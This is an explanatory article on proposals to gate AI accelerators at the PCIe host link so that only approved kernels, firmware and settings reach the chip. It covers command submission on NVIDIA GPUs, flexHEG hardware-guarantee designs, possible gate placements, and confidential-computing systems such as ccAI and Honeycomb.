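# Admitting only approved kernels and firmware to AI accelerators at the host link

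## What passes between a computer and its AI chip?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, mainly multiplying large matrices. Graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA and AMD are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. An accelerator relies on an ordinary processor in the same server, called the host, to supply data, the small programs that process the data, and the commands that start those programs. Most of this travels over the host link, usually PCI Express (PCIe), a standard connection also used by network cards and solid-state drives.

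Because so much reaches the accelerator over one link, several researchers have proposed putting a checkpoint there. Under this approach, called admission control, a device or piece of code on the link (a gate) examines each program, firmware image or setting before the accelerator can use it, and blocks anything an agreed party has not approved. They hope this would let a company or state make credible promises about what its chips compute. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses monitoring the programs sent to an accelerator as one source of evidence for such promises. There is no public record of anyone deploying such a gate for governance. Much of the practical evidence comes from confidential computing, a branch of computer security that hides code and data from the owner of the machine they run on. Its researchers have had to study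 the same link closely.

### One multiplication, followed to the chip

A programmer using PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework, multiplies two matrices by writing `c = a @ b`. Suppose each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers. Each fills 32 MiB of memory (about 34 million bytes), and multiplying them takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications.

PyTorch leaves that arithmetic to a kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) timed the steps that lead to a kernel running on NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs. The Python call first reaches ATen, PyTorch's internal library of operations, which looks up the matrices' properties and selects the software to handle them. For a matrix multiplication, this is often cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of ready-made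 linear algebra kernels, which uses rules of thumb to choose among its variants. Simpler operations don't use NVIDIA's library. PyTorch can also generate new kernels for a particular program, sometimes while the program is running (just-in-time compilation).

The request then goes to the driver, the software that translates it into commands for the hardware. Before the kernel can run, its machine code and the two matrices must be in the accelerator's memory. The driver arranges the copying, and the accelerator does most of it by direct memory access (DMA), reading the host's memory without the host's processor moving each piece. The host can also reach the device more directly through memory-mapped input/output (MMIO), in which certain memory addresses lead to the device's control registers, so that writing to an address sets the register. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats both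 as common to GPUs, neural processing units and programmable chips, with DMA carrying data and code and MMIO carrying commands and status.

On NVIDIA's chips the division is less clean, since most of a command also goes by DMA. The company keeps the relevant part of its driver closed. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, got round this by setting a hardware trap on the last register that the driver writes. Each write paused the driver and left a complete set of commands in memory for them to read. On their machine, which had an NVIDIA A40 GPU, work reached the chip in this order:

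1. The driver writes the commands into a buffer in the host's memory.
2. It adds an 8-byte entry to a list, giving the address and length of the new commands. The buffer and the list together make up the command queue.
3. It writes a 32-bit number, which identifies the queue, to a register known as the doorbell. This is an MMIO write.
4. The chip reads the new entry, fetches the commands by DMA and passes them to the right engine, for instance the one that computes or the one that copies.
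5. When the work is done, the chip writes an agreed value to an agreed address, where the host's software can look for it.

The part of the driver that submits work to the chip runs inside the application's process. At its request, the operating system sets up the memory mappings beforehand. The driver then rings the doorbell directly, so individual submissions do not ordinarily pass through the operating system.

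In *Honeycomb*, a security system for AMD GPUs (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a launch command specifies the kernel to run, its arguments, the number of threads (parallel copies of the kernel's instructions) and, optionally, the amount of fast on-chip scratch memory. For the multiplication above, the arguments would include the addresses of `a`, `b` and `c` and their dimensions. The commands are small. When Yan and colleagues launched a single kernel through CUDA Graphs, NVIDIA's facility for submitting prepared sequences of work, the commands came to 340 bytes. A command to copy 64 MB of data took 60 bytes.

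The copying itself is slower, taking the A40 about 1.4 milliseconds for a block the size of one of these matrices. The command for such a large block holds only the source and destination addresses. But Yan and colleagues found that for copies below 24 KiB the driver placed the data inside the command buffer, so commands and data sometimes travel together.

### Firmware, kernels and configuration

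Data account for most of the bytes on the link. A language model with three billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has about 6 GB of weights. The kind of gate considered here would let data through and check only firmware, kernels and configuration commands, which vary widely in size and even more in how often they cross the link.

Firmware is the low-level code that runs on the accelerator's own control processors. In recent NVIDIA GPUs, the largest piece runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP). NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* explains that the GSP takes over initialization and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the host. The firmware comes with the driver, in files that each serve one or more chip architectures. Debian's *firmware-nvidia-gsp*, which packages these files for one driver version, takes up 60.7 MB when installed, so the image for a given chip is probably tens of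 megabytes. The image crosses the link when the driver starts the chip, which may happen rarely on a busy server. New versions are more of a burden for an approver (the party whose signature the gate requires), because the interface between driver and firmware is not stable. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* points out that new driver versions bring revised firmware.

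Firmware is also the only item that accelerators already check on arrival. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the procedure for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. A small security processor inside the GPU starts from read-only memory when the power comes on. The driver sends it the address of the first firmware image, along with a hash, a public key and a signature, and the image runs only if it passes the check.

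Kernels cross the link when a program starts or when it first needs them. A kernel's machine code usually takes up kilobytes to hundreds of kilobytes, though a library such as cuBLAS holds many variants. Launch commands cross far more often. Vellaisamy and colleagues counted 15,369 kernel launches when the language model Llama-3.2-3B produced ten tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of four simultaneous requests. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B, serving one request, made about 8,400 launches to produce ten tokens in around 190 milliseconds, or roughly 45,000 launches a second. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, make even more launches. One of them, OLMoE-1B/7B, made 93,053 in the test with four requests.

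These counts depend heavily on the software. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports about 283 launches per token for Qwen-2.5-7B (about ten for each of its 28 layers, plus three for the model as a whole). Vellaisamy and colleagues found 1,537 for Llama-3.2-3B, a model less than half the size. The two set-ups presumably divide the same sort of work into kernels differently. In an extreme case, *FlashMoE* (2025) uses one long-running kernel to do what other systems do with up to 550 short ones. Launch counts are therefore a poor measure of how much computation has taken place.

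Configuration commands are the most varied of the three. They set clock speeds, map memory addresses, divide a GPU among several virtual machines, turn error correction on or off and switch security modes. Some settings persist after a restart. The Linux kernel documentation describes "knobs" that each have an active value, in force now, and a persistent value, which the chip stores and applies at later start-ups. Each setting may be small (a knob's state is 16 bits), but there are many of them. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) decoded 1,588 types of command on the channel between NVIDIA's driver and the GSP. They also read the whole 16 MB range of addresses that leads to an H100's registers, four bytes at a time. With the chip's confidential mode off, 7.94% of the locations (about 333,000) returned a value other than zero or an error, and public documentation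 explains only a few of these.

Most configuration happens in bursts, when a machine starts, a program begins or an operator changes a mode. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the whole life of one virtual machine, which is fewer than the kernel launches needed to generate ten tokens of text. Configuration commands are small and infrequent, but they affect the meaning of all other traffic. The same address in a launch command points to different data under different memory maps, so a gate that approved kernels but ignored the memory map could not determine what data the kernels were working on.

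### How a gate could recognise an approved item

The basic tools are old ones from cryptography. Suppose the matrix-multiplication kernel's machine code is a 40,000-byte file that an approver has examined and found acceptable.

The approver first computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that depends on every bit. With SHA-384, the function that NVIDIA's firmware check uses, the fingerprint is 48 bytes long whatever the size of the file. Changing one instruction in the kernel gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. The simplest gate stores a list of approved hashes, an allowlist. When a kernel arrives, the gate computes its hash and looks for it in the list, and refuses the kernel if it is not there. Such a list can be short. Llama-3.2-3B used 76 kernels in the test above, counting by name, and 76 hashes take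 up 3,648 bytes. (One name may cover several compiled variants, so a real list would probably be longer.)

A fixed list needs updating whenever somebody writes a new kernel. Digital signatures avoid this. The approver uses a secret key to compute a signature from the kernel's hash, and the gate checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. The gate can then admit a new kernel that arrives with a valid signature, without needing an update. However, anyone who obtains the secret key can approve anything.

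The steps so far give no assurance to anyone beyond the gate. An inspector in another country may want to know that the gate exists and which rules it applies. The inspector could learn this through attestation, in which a device sends a signed report of its own hardware, firmware and settings. NVIDIA's H100 already produces such a report. According to Gu and colleagues, it contains 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component, and its signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. The recipient compares the records with NVIDIA's reference values and rejects the chip if any differ. In the example, an attesting gate could report the hashes of its code and allowlist, and the inspector could check that the multiplication kernel was on the list.

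All of this establishes identity and origin. A valid signature on a kernel proves that the approver's key signed exactly those bytes, but it doesn't prove that the approver understood what the bytes do.

### Loaded once, launched many times

Loading a kernel and launching it are separate events, and the difference affects almost any guarantee a gate could provide. According to Mai and colleagues, an application first loads a binary file containing its kernels into the GPU's memory, then submits launch requests that refer to them. The machine code crosses the link once. In the Llama-3.2-3B test, each kernel name accounted for about 200 launches on average within ten tokens, and a server that runs for weeks would launch the same code many millions of times.

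A gate that checks kernels when they are loaded adds no delay to later launches. An H100 takes about 4.7 microseconds to get from the launch call to the start of even an empty kernel, so a five-microsecond check at each launch would roughly double the minimum delay. Partly for this reason, Mai and colleagues analyse kernels when they are loaded, and they report a slowdown of around 2% for language models.

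But a check on the code does not cover the arguments, which are new at each launch. *Honeycomb* gives the example of a kernel that fills a region of memory with a given value. The code is a few instructions long and harmless in itself, but the arguments determine which region it fills. With the wrong address, it could overwrite another program's data unless something else, such as the memory map or a rule about permitted addresses, prevented it. The kernel's hash is the same whichever address it is given. Similarly, the multiplication kernel may help to answer a customer's question in one launch and to train a new model in the next, with the same hash each time. Honeycomb therefore has a second component that monitors launches to ensure that applications run only validated kernels with proper parameters.

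Launches also don't always cross the link one by one. With CUDA Graphs, a program can prepare a sequence of kernels, upload its description and later start the whole sequence with a short command. Yan and colleagues tested chains of up to 2,000 kernels. Starting the longest chain took 45,476 bytes of commands under CUDA 11.8, an older version of NVIDIA's software, but 2,216 bytes and a single ring of the doorbell under CUDA 13.0. That is about one byte per kernel, too little to name each kernel and its arguments, so those details must already have been on the chip. To determine what such a command would start, a gate would need a record of what it had let through before.

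Admission control therefore works from partial evidence. A gate can establish that certain code entered the chip under certain firmware and settings, and with more effort it can follow the launches and their arguments, but it cannot observe the arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne suggest monitoring kernels, on the condition that one trusts the accelerator to execute the instructions it receives. Even if that trust is justified, approving a set of parts is not the same as approving the computation someone builds from them. The following sections examine how much anyone can guarantee about a computation by controlling what enters the chip.

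## Who has proposed a gate on this link, and how would it be built?

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), a short memo for funders and engineers, gives the plainest description of such a gate. It proposes an "accelerator interlock" that would make executable instructions pass through a separate compliance processor before the main chip could load them. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by skilled physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and the people who make the rules should be able to change them without changing the hardware. Its writers expected to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, given a concerted research effort.

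The original concept came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report that Dalrymple co-authored, develops the concept into a fuller design. Its interlock prevents the accelerator from executing any instruction that the secure processor has not marked as permitted. For example, if several groups of chips had each produced part of a training result, the secure processor could add up the computation behind each part and refuse to let the parts be combined if the total exceeded an agreed limit. Such a rule needs much more than an allowlist, because the kernel that combines the parts may be ordinary, and the decision to refuse it depends on how much computation went into its inputs.

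A three-part report commissioned by ARIA followed in April 2025. Petrie and Aarne wrote the part on engineering. The interim report's four authors wrote the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that Dalrymple's original plan is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. He had imagined chips that enforced a shared rulebook by themselves, without bugs, without reporting to any authority and without a register of owners. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check. A device that has never been widely used also wouldn't deserve the trust the scheme requires, so somebody would have to inspect the devices, and inspectors need to know where they are. The 2025 design can be configured to enforce rules or only to verify its owner's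 claims, so a gate that blocks kernels is one of several possible configurations.

### Processor, enclosure and interlock

The guarantee processor (the compliance or secure processor of the 2024 documents) is a small general-purpose computer that applies the rules. It needs its own clock, a source of random numbers and hardware for checking signatures. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units they count on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, so that it could spot-check the accelerator's results. A gate that only compared hashes would need far less computing power. Making a processor that rival states trust is harder. One suggestion is to publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another is to buy processors from three manufacturers and have them vote on each decision.

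The secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator and the guarantee processor, because an owner who could rewire the board could route traffic around the gate. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector afterward that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the breach with sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in the walls, and the device immediately erases its secret keys or permanently disables the accelerator. Promises about future use require a tamper-responsive enclosure, since an inspector who arrives a month later cannot undo a training run.

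Companies have sold such enclosures for cryptographic processors for decades, but AI chips give off far more heat. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues calculated that a 700-watt chip cooled through two centimetres of solid copper would run 42 °C hotter than the outside surface, and Petrie and Aarne put NVIDIA's B200 at up to 1,200 watts. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues also called it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne judged that states probably could, at a cost per device that they found hard to estimate. That cost matters because a large training run would need thousands of unlocked chips.

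The interlock puts the guarantee processor, or a buffer that it can read, on the only route by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. The gate can treat the accelerator as a black box, so it doesn't have to rely on anything the accelerator reports about itself and is easier to adapt to a new model of chip. However, the interlock has to keep up with the traffic, which varies by route. Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes a second between an H100 and its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs) and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe. They estimate that encrypting all of this traffic would take arithmetic equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's capacity respectively, which makes PCIe the easiest of the three to guard by that measure.

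### Which placements could block a kernel

Petrie and Aarne compare several locations for the guarantee processor, mainly by what it could observe from each. But a device that can observe a kernel can block it only if the kernel has to pass through the device, or if the device controls something the accelerator cannot run without. The table applies that test to their main options and adds a relay directly on the host link, which is one way to build the separate relay or switch they list as a possible interlock.

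| Placement | What it could observe | What it could block | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator die | Potentially everything, including memory | Kernels, firmware and settings, if the maker builds the check into the loading path | Depends on the maker, and outsiders cannot easily audit a closed design |
| Chiplet beside the die | All traffic on the routes that pass through it | Anything arriving by those routes | Little space and tight limits on delay |
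| Relay on the host link | Everything the host sends | Kernels, firmware and commands from the host | An owner may try to detach it, and other routes into the chip remain |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and accelerator memory by DMA | Traffic to and from other servers | Kernels from the local host do not normally pass through it |
| Management module | Power use, and perhaps memory | Nothing on the link, though it might cut the server's power | Off the main data path, so its readings are easier to falsify |
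| Spare PCIe slot | Accelerator memory by DMA | Nothing on its own | Other components could falsify what it reads |

Much of the hardware for a gate on the die already exists. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which make up the GSP, with access to the whole chip. A firmware update could in principle make them enforce rules, but only NVIDIA can sign one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are wary of relying on the accelerator's own security features in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), because the makers of fast chips have commercial reasons to favour speed over security and nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. In their example, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

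The interim report favours a separate chip for related reasons. Outsiders could audit it more easily than a block inside a closed design, and engineers could reuse it with different accelerators. However, someone might divert accelerators from the supply chain before anyone attached the gate. Petrie and colleagues propose pairing each accelerator cryptographically with its gate, so that the accelerator will not run without it. The accelerator's manufacturer would have to build in this pairing, even though the gate was designed to need little help from the manufacturer.

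Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for third parties to modify. Data-centre operators can already swap one maker's card for another's, and Amazon uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers. A card with an interlock could limit how many chips train together, encrypt model weights before they leave the server, or read the accelerator's memory to look for code that should not be there. In a typical server, however, kernels go from the host to the accelerator without crossing the network card. The card could report a forbidden kernel after it had loaded, but could not block it unless the server's designers rerouted the host's traffic.

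A guarantee processor in a spare drive slot could likewise only observe, because it would sit beside the path from host to accelerator. Some NVIDIA server trays have eight slots for PCIe drives, and a processor in an unused one could read the accelerator's memory through a facility that NVIDIA provides for third-party devices, but NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks such reads. A relay on the path itself can also block traffic, and the research system ccAI uses such a relay to protect a customer's data.

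### How long it would take

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator, or onto its circuit board, would give the best security and the longest wait. Petrie and Aarne put the wait at 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work in earnest. The figure is the sum of two estimates:

- Adding the changes to all leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. The authors call this a rough estimate. NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules, though some sources suggest three years for a major change of architecture.
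- Older chips would then need 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, counting from the launch of the new generation. This comes from figures that the research group Epoch AI compiled on the installed stock of NVIDIA chips.

The second estimate depends on the stock of computing power continuing to grow fast, because new chips displace old ones mostly by outnumbering them. Slower growth would lengthen the wait. By this estimate, if manufacturers began in January 2027, gated chips would displace the others at the frontier between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

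The authors had hoped for deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the second half of the decade, so they emphasised parts that someone other than the chip's maker could add to existing machines. They think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working system, and that deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fitted easily. Their estimates for the separate pieces add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, before integration. About 24 of these would go on describing and checking what the accelerators compute, including four on tools that translate kernels into a common descriptive language. The plan would produce a trustworthy record of what chips do, but it contains no allowlist of kernels, so anyone who wanted a gate would still have to write the rules for approval.

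### Approved workloads, certificates and licences

Scher and Thiergart (2024) come closer to admission control in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of dozens of ways for states to check on each other. Under "workload approval", chips run only workloads that a verifier has examined and signed. Under an "allow list operation stack", an international authority certifies specific operations, such as running the Llama 70B language model on a particular NVIDIA server, and issues the GPU code for them. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of both as medium and expect each to take two to five years. They give the same rating to flexHEG, which could serve as the hardware for either.

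They are more doubtful about the opposite approach, a list of forbidden operations. The obvious candidate is backpropagation, the training step that works out how to adjust a model's weights. It is mathematically similar to operations a model performs in ordinary use, so a filter would struggle to tell them apart. They give this idea a low rating and a range of 2 to 15 years, and say it may be impossible.

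These ratings are less encouraging than they look. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the technical problems in a year, and all the estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the figures. They also note that a verifier may be unable to approve workloads without extensive access to the developer's algorithms. Their allowlist would also make the authority a supplier of software, a drawback they do not discuss. A company that serves a few popular models might tolerate this, but researchers who write new kernels every day would have to wait for the authority to certify each one.

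The 2025 flexHEG overview proposes a milder version. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign certain workloads as safe, such as a specific model running with specific safeguards, and a chip without a current operating licence would still run them. If the signed workloads included the most popular models, most chips that serve users might never need a licence, and only developers would have to apply for one. They note that irrevocable approval is dangerous, since people may discover what a model can do long after its release.

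Baker and colleagues propose that the accelerator sign a certificate for each result, stating which code and data produced it. A verifier could then check a developer's account of how a model was made. They would rely on secure boot to keep the certificates complete, so that a developer could not delete an inconvenient one. Certificates alone would not stop a violation, but combined with expiring licences they give what Baker and colleagues call compliance-locked chips, which slow down unless the verifier periodically confirms that their certificates are in order. Such a chip would slow down after a violation, at the next renewal, whereas a gate on the host link would try to prevent the violation.

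A licence can also work without any knowledge of the workload. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits across an accelerator. Each circuit controls an essential function, such as routing data, and stops performing it when its licence runs out. Anyone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Each circuit takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy only about 0.5% of an H100. The circuits count operations and do not identify kernels, so they authorise use of the chip in general. Petrie mentions licences for particular model weights or approved workloads as future work. Those licences would require a trustworthy signal to each circuit identifying the running workload, and supplying that signal is the same problem a gate has to solve.

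### Guarding against the user

A gate could borrow much from confidential computing, but the designers of that technology had a different adversary in mind. For example, a hospital might rent GPUs from a cloud company to analyse patient records that it does not want the company to see. The hospital chooses the software, the hardware isolates it from the company's staff, and attestation assures the hospital that the protection is switched on. Baker and colleagues describe this as the more common use of the technology, although it can also let several parties compute jointly on data that they keep from one another. In governance, the party under suspicion is the AI developer who uses the chips and often owns the servers and the building too.

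This affects who may control the settings. The hospital has every reason to leave its protection on, so letting it turn the protection off does no harm. A developer under a rule may want the gate off, so the gate must have no off switch, or none the developer can reach. Petrie and Aarne raise the point about trusted execution environments, the isolated areas in which confidential software runs. These make it hard to falsify a record of what ran, but a developer can always run something else outside them. They can therefore help verify past work but cannot enforce a rule about future work.

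The two cases also differ in which software can be trusted. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver runs inside an isolated area on the host's processor, and the hospital can trust it because it works on the hospital's behalf. In the governance case, the driver belongs to the developer, so the gate has to check anything the driver reports about a kernel, such as its name or purpose. Control of the keys also depends on trust. Baker and colleagues observe that the hardware vendor usually decides which firmware secure boot will accept, and that a verifier who distrusts the vendor would need to take over that authority, which they think may be feasible.

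Physical security needs the most rethinking. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA does not claim that its confidential computing withstands sophisticated physical tampering. Many cloud customers can accept this because a provider that attacked their machines would risk its business. But an owner who wants to escape a rule can take a machine apart in private, with plenty of time, which explains why so much of the flexHEG design concerns the enclosure.

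An engineer who borrows a confidential-computing device for governance can keep its methods for reading traffic and most of its speed measurements, but needs a new argument that it is secure, with the user as the attacker. The user also has a new concern, because a processor that reads every instruction and all the data could spy on them. To address this, the flexHEG proposal requires open designs and rules out any report that the owner has not had the chance to review.

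### Prototypes, manufacturers and the law

When the interim report came out, a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. It was meant as a starting point for other researchers, and the authors did not expect it to meet their full security requirements. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne described in 2025 measures an accelerator's power consumption at high resolution, which could help distinguish types of workload. However, it measures from outside the chip and cannot refuse a kernel.

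Work on certificates is further along. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been developing signed records of the software and data used to train a model, and a limited version is available as open source. The UK AI Security Institute has also run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing the model or the questions. All of these run on commercial hardware and rely on whatever security its makers provided.

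A gate inside the accelerator would need the manufacturers' consent, and NVIDIA, the largest of them, would probably object. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that GPUs should have neither kill switches nor backdoors. An approver who could refuse every kernel would have something close to a kill switch.

American policy on chip security has concentrated on where chips are and who can access them. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules issued by the US government in January 2025, linked some exports to checks on the chips' location, protection against tampering and strict limits on access to model weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress that month, would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location and would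 require exporters to report diverted chips. Neither text requires a chip to refuse an unapproved kernel. The near-term flexHEG recommendations to governments, made in 2025, cover location checks, encryption, responses to tampering and attestation, but leave the approval of workloads to later research.

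## How can a gate read commands and memory transfers?

Everything on a PCIe link travels in packets, and a relay on the link can read every packet. Each has a header in a standard, published format and often a payload. The header gives the packet's type (such as a memory read or write), its sender and recipient, an address and the length of the data. Wang and colleagues built their ccAI system at this level because all PCIe accelerators use the same header format, even though their internal designs and drivers differ.

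A gate can enforce simple rules using only a packet's header. For example, it can block a packet that comes from the wrong machine or is going to a forbidden register. Rules about kernels are harder to enforce because they depend on the payload, and each chip maker chooses how to arrange it. Four bytes sent to an accelerator could be a neural network weight, part of a kernel or part of a command to start one, and the header may be the same in all three cases.

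### From the doorbell to the command

On NVIDIA's chips, the doorbell write that announces new work contains only the number of a queue. Yan and colleagues worked back from that number to the commands in five steps:

1. They looked up the queue in the driver's records, which gave the address of its list of entries and the position of the newest entry.
2. Each entry takes 8 bytes, so they could calculate where the newest one began.
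3. The result was a virtual address, so they used the GPU's page tables to find the physical memory behind it.
4. They read the entry, which gave the address and length of the new commands, and translated that address in the same way.
5. They read the commands and decoded them using definitions from NVIDIA's open-source driver.

In one trace, the list began at address 0x20021b000 and the new entry was second, at 0x20021b008. That entry pointed to fifteen 4-byte words that made up a command to copy 64 MB. The first word, 0x20048100, is a header indicating that the next four words are values for four consecutive copy engine registers, starting with register 0x400. Those four words hold the source and destination addresses, each split into two halves. Later words set the length and start the copy. A decoder that misread the count in the header would mistake part of an address for a new header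 and decode everything after it incorrectly.

Yan and colleagues modified the part of the driver that runs in the operating system. That part keeps records of where each queue and page table is. A separate gate on the link would lack these records, so it would have to build them by watching the driver set up each queue, or get them from the driver and verify them. It would also have to piece together traffic flowing in both directions. On the machine they studied, the list of entries was in the GPU's memory, so the entries crossed the link as writes from the host. The commands were in the host's memory and crossed later, as replies to read requests from the GPU. Under the PCIe standard, such a reply has a tag that matches it to its request but doesn't include the full address, so the gate would have to remember every unanswered read request.

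The published definitions also have gaps. Yan and colleagues could recover the field names for many of the commands that start a CUDA graph (NVIDIA's prepared sequence of kernels), but not what the fields mean, because the names are internal terms that NVIDIA has not explained. They compared the sizes of the commands instead of guessing, but a gate has to pass or refuse each command. If it passes commands it cannot interpret, it may let through a forbidden launch, and if it refuses them, ordinary software stops working.

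Commercial pressure tends to make this worse, since shorter commands are usually faster. The newer of two CUDA versions used far fewer bytes to start a graph of 2,000 kernels, and the host's launch time fell from 209 microseconds to 5.9. The best remedy would be for manufacturers to publish their formats, or at least a subset that is enough for AI work and that the driver could keep to. Otherwise, an approver would have to repeat the reverse engineering as formats changed.

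### Telling code from data

A kernel's code arrives by DMA, as data does, before any command to launch it. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) explains that the launch command gives the code's address in GPU memory and the instruction to start from. A gate might not be able to identify a block of bytes as a program until that command arrives, perhaps an hour after it let the block through.

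The gate could hash every transfer in case it contained code. That would take hardware fast enough to keep up with the link, and a hash would match only if the gate knew where in the transfer the kernel began and ended. To avoid hashing everything, the driver could declare each upload of code, and the gate would hash only the declared bytes. If the hash was on its allowlist, the gate would record where in the accelerator's memory the code went, and it would refuse any launch that pointed anywhere else. A false declaration wouldn't help a user run unapproved code, because undeclared code could never start. All of this depends on the gate being able to decode launch commands and follow the memory map.

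### Filtering by sender and address

ccAI needs much less decoding, because its purpose is only to protect a cloud customer's data from the cloud's operator. Its hardware is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA sits between the server's PCIe bus and the accelerator, so all traffic between them goes through it. The customer's applications and the ordinary driver run in a protected virtual machine on the host. A small added program in that machine encrypts outgoing data, and the FPGA decrypts them just before they reach the accelerator.

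The FPGA compares each packet with two tables of rules. The first contains the permitted combinations of packet type and sender. A packet that fits one of them goes on to the second table, which also takes account of the recipient and the address. Between them, the tables assign one of four actions:

- block the packet;
- check the integrity of the payload and encrypt or decrypt it, which is the treatment for sensitive data;
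- check the integrity of an unencrypted payload and apply a further test, such as whether a page-table register is receiving a correct value;
- pass the packet on unchanged, as with most interrupts.

Wang and colleagues give these examples of rules in the second table:

| Packet type | Sender | Recipient | Address range | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write (command) | Protected machine | ccAI's own hardware | 0x6000–0x7000 | Check and decrypt |
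| Write (command) | Protected machine | Accelerator | 0x8000–0x9000 | Check unencrypted payload |
| Write (data) | Protected machine | Accelerator | 0x1000–0x5000 | Check and decrypt |
| Read (command) | Protected machine | Accelerator | 0x1000–0x5000 | Pass unchanged |

Suppose the customer's driver writes a value to a register at address 0x8010. The first table permits the packet because it is a memory write from the protected machine. The packet matches the second row of the second table, so ccAI checks that it is unaltered, tests the value if the register is sensitive, and forwards it. If the cloud operator's software sent the same write, the sender would not match any permitted combination, so a catch-all rule at the end of the first table would block it.

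Now suppose the packet holds part of a kernel and is bound for address 0x2000. It matches the third row, as do packets carrying the model's weights and the customer's prompts. ccAI checks the payload's integrity, decrypts it and passes it on. The check proves that the protected machine sent exactly those bytes, but ccAI does not examine what they would do when run.

The prototype worked with three NVIDIA GPUs, a GPU from the Chinese company Enflame and a neural processing unit from Tenstorrent, without changes to their drivers. Wang and colleagues report a slowdown of between 0.05% and 5.67% with the language model Llama-2-7B on an NVIDIA A100, although one bar in their chart of the delay before the first token shows 6.13%. Total response time rose by less than 1% for one prompt at a time and by between 5% and 6% for batches of 24 or more.

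These are good results for a device that handles every packet, but Wang and colleagues tested only models answering prompts, not training, and used a single accelerator behind each FPGA. Before optimisation, the host software repeatedly queried the FPGA for the details of each transfer, and responses took roughly eight to ten times as long. A governance gate that checked each item with the host or a remote approver could cause similar delays.

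Turning ccAI into such a gate would take several changes. It assumes the accelerator's firmware is free of malicious code, so somebody would have to check the firmware separately. Authorised users set its rules, but a governance version would have to accept only rules signed by the approver. The FPGA would also need a new stage to find kernels and compare them with an allowlist, because its tables hold short rules about headers (32 bytes each, with room for at most 128 in 4 KB of address space).

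The chip may have room for that stage. The packet filter takes up about 5% of the prototype's logic, while the part that encrypts, decrypts and checks payloads takes up about 80%. A gate without encryption could use much of that 80% for decoding and hashing.

### Checking at either end of the link

The accelerator must decode every command, so a check inside it would not need to reconstruct anything from packets. Volos and colleagues proposed changing the command processor, the part of a GPU that fetches commands and passes them to the right engine. In their design, an application shares a secret key with the command processor, which rejects any command on that application's queue that does not use the key. A counter prevents anyone from dropping, repeating or reordering commands.

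Their design also removes the driver's control of the page tables. The driver can still propose where to place something in memory, but it has to request the change from the command processor. The command processor records the owner of each 4 KB page and denies one application access to another's pages. On a GPU with 6 GB of memory, the record takes 12 MB. Another new command returns a cryptographic digest of a chosen region of memory. A governance version could use something similar to confirm that an approved kernel was still intact in the accelerator's memory before launching it.

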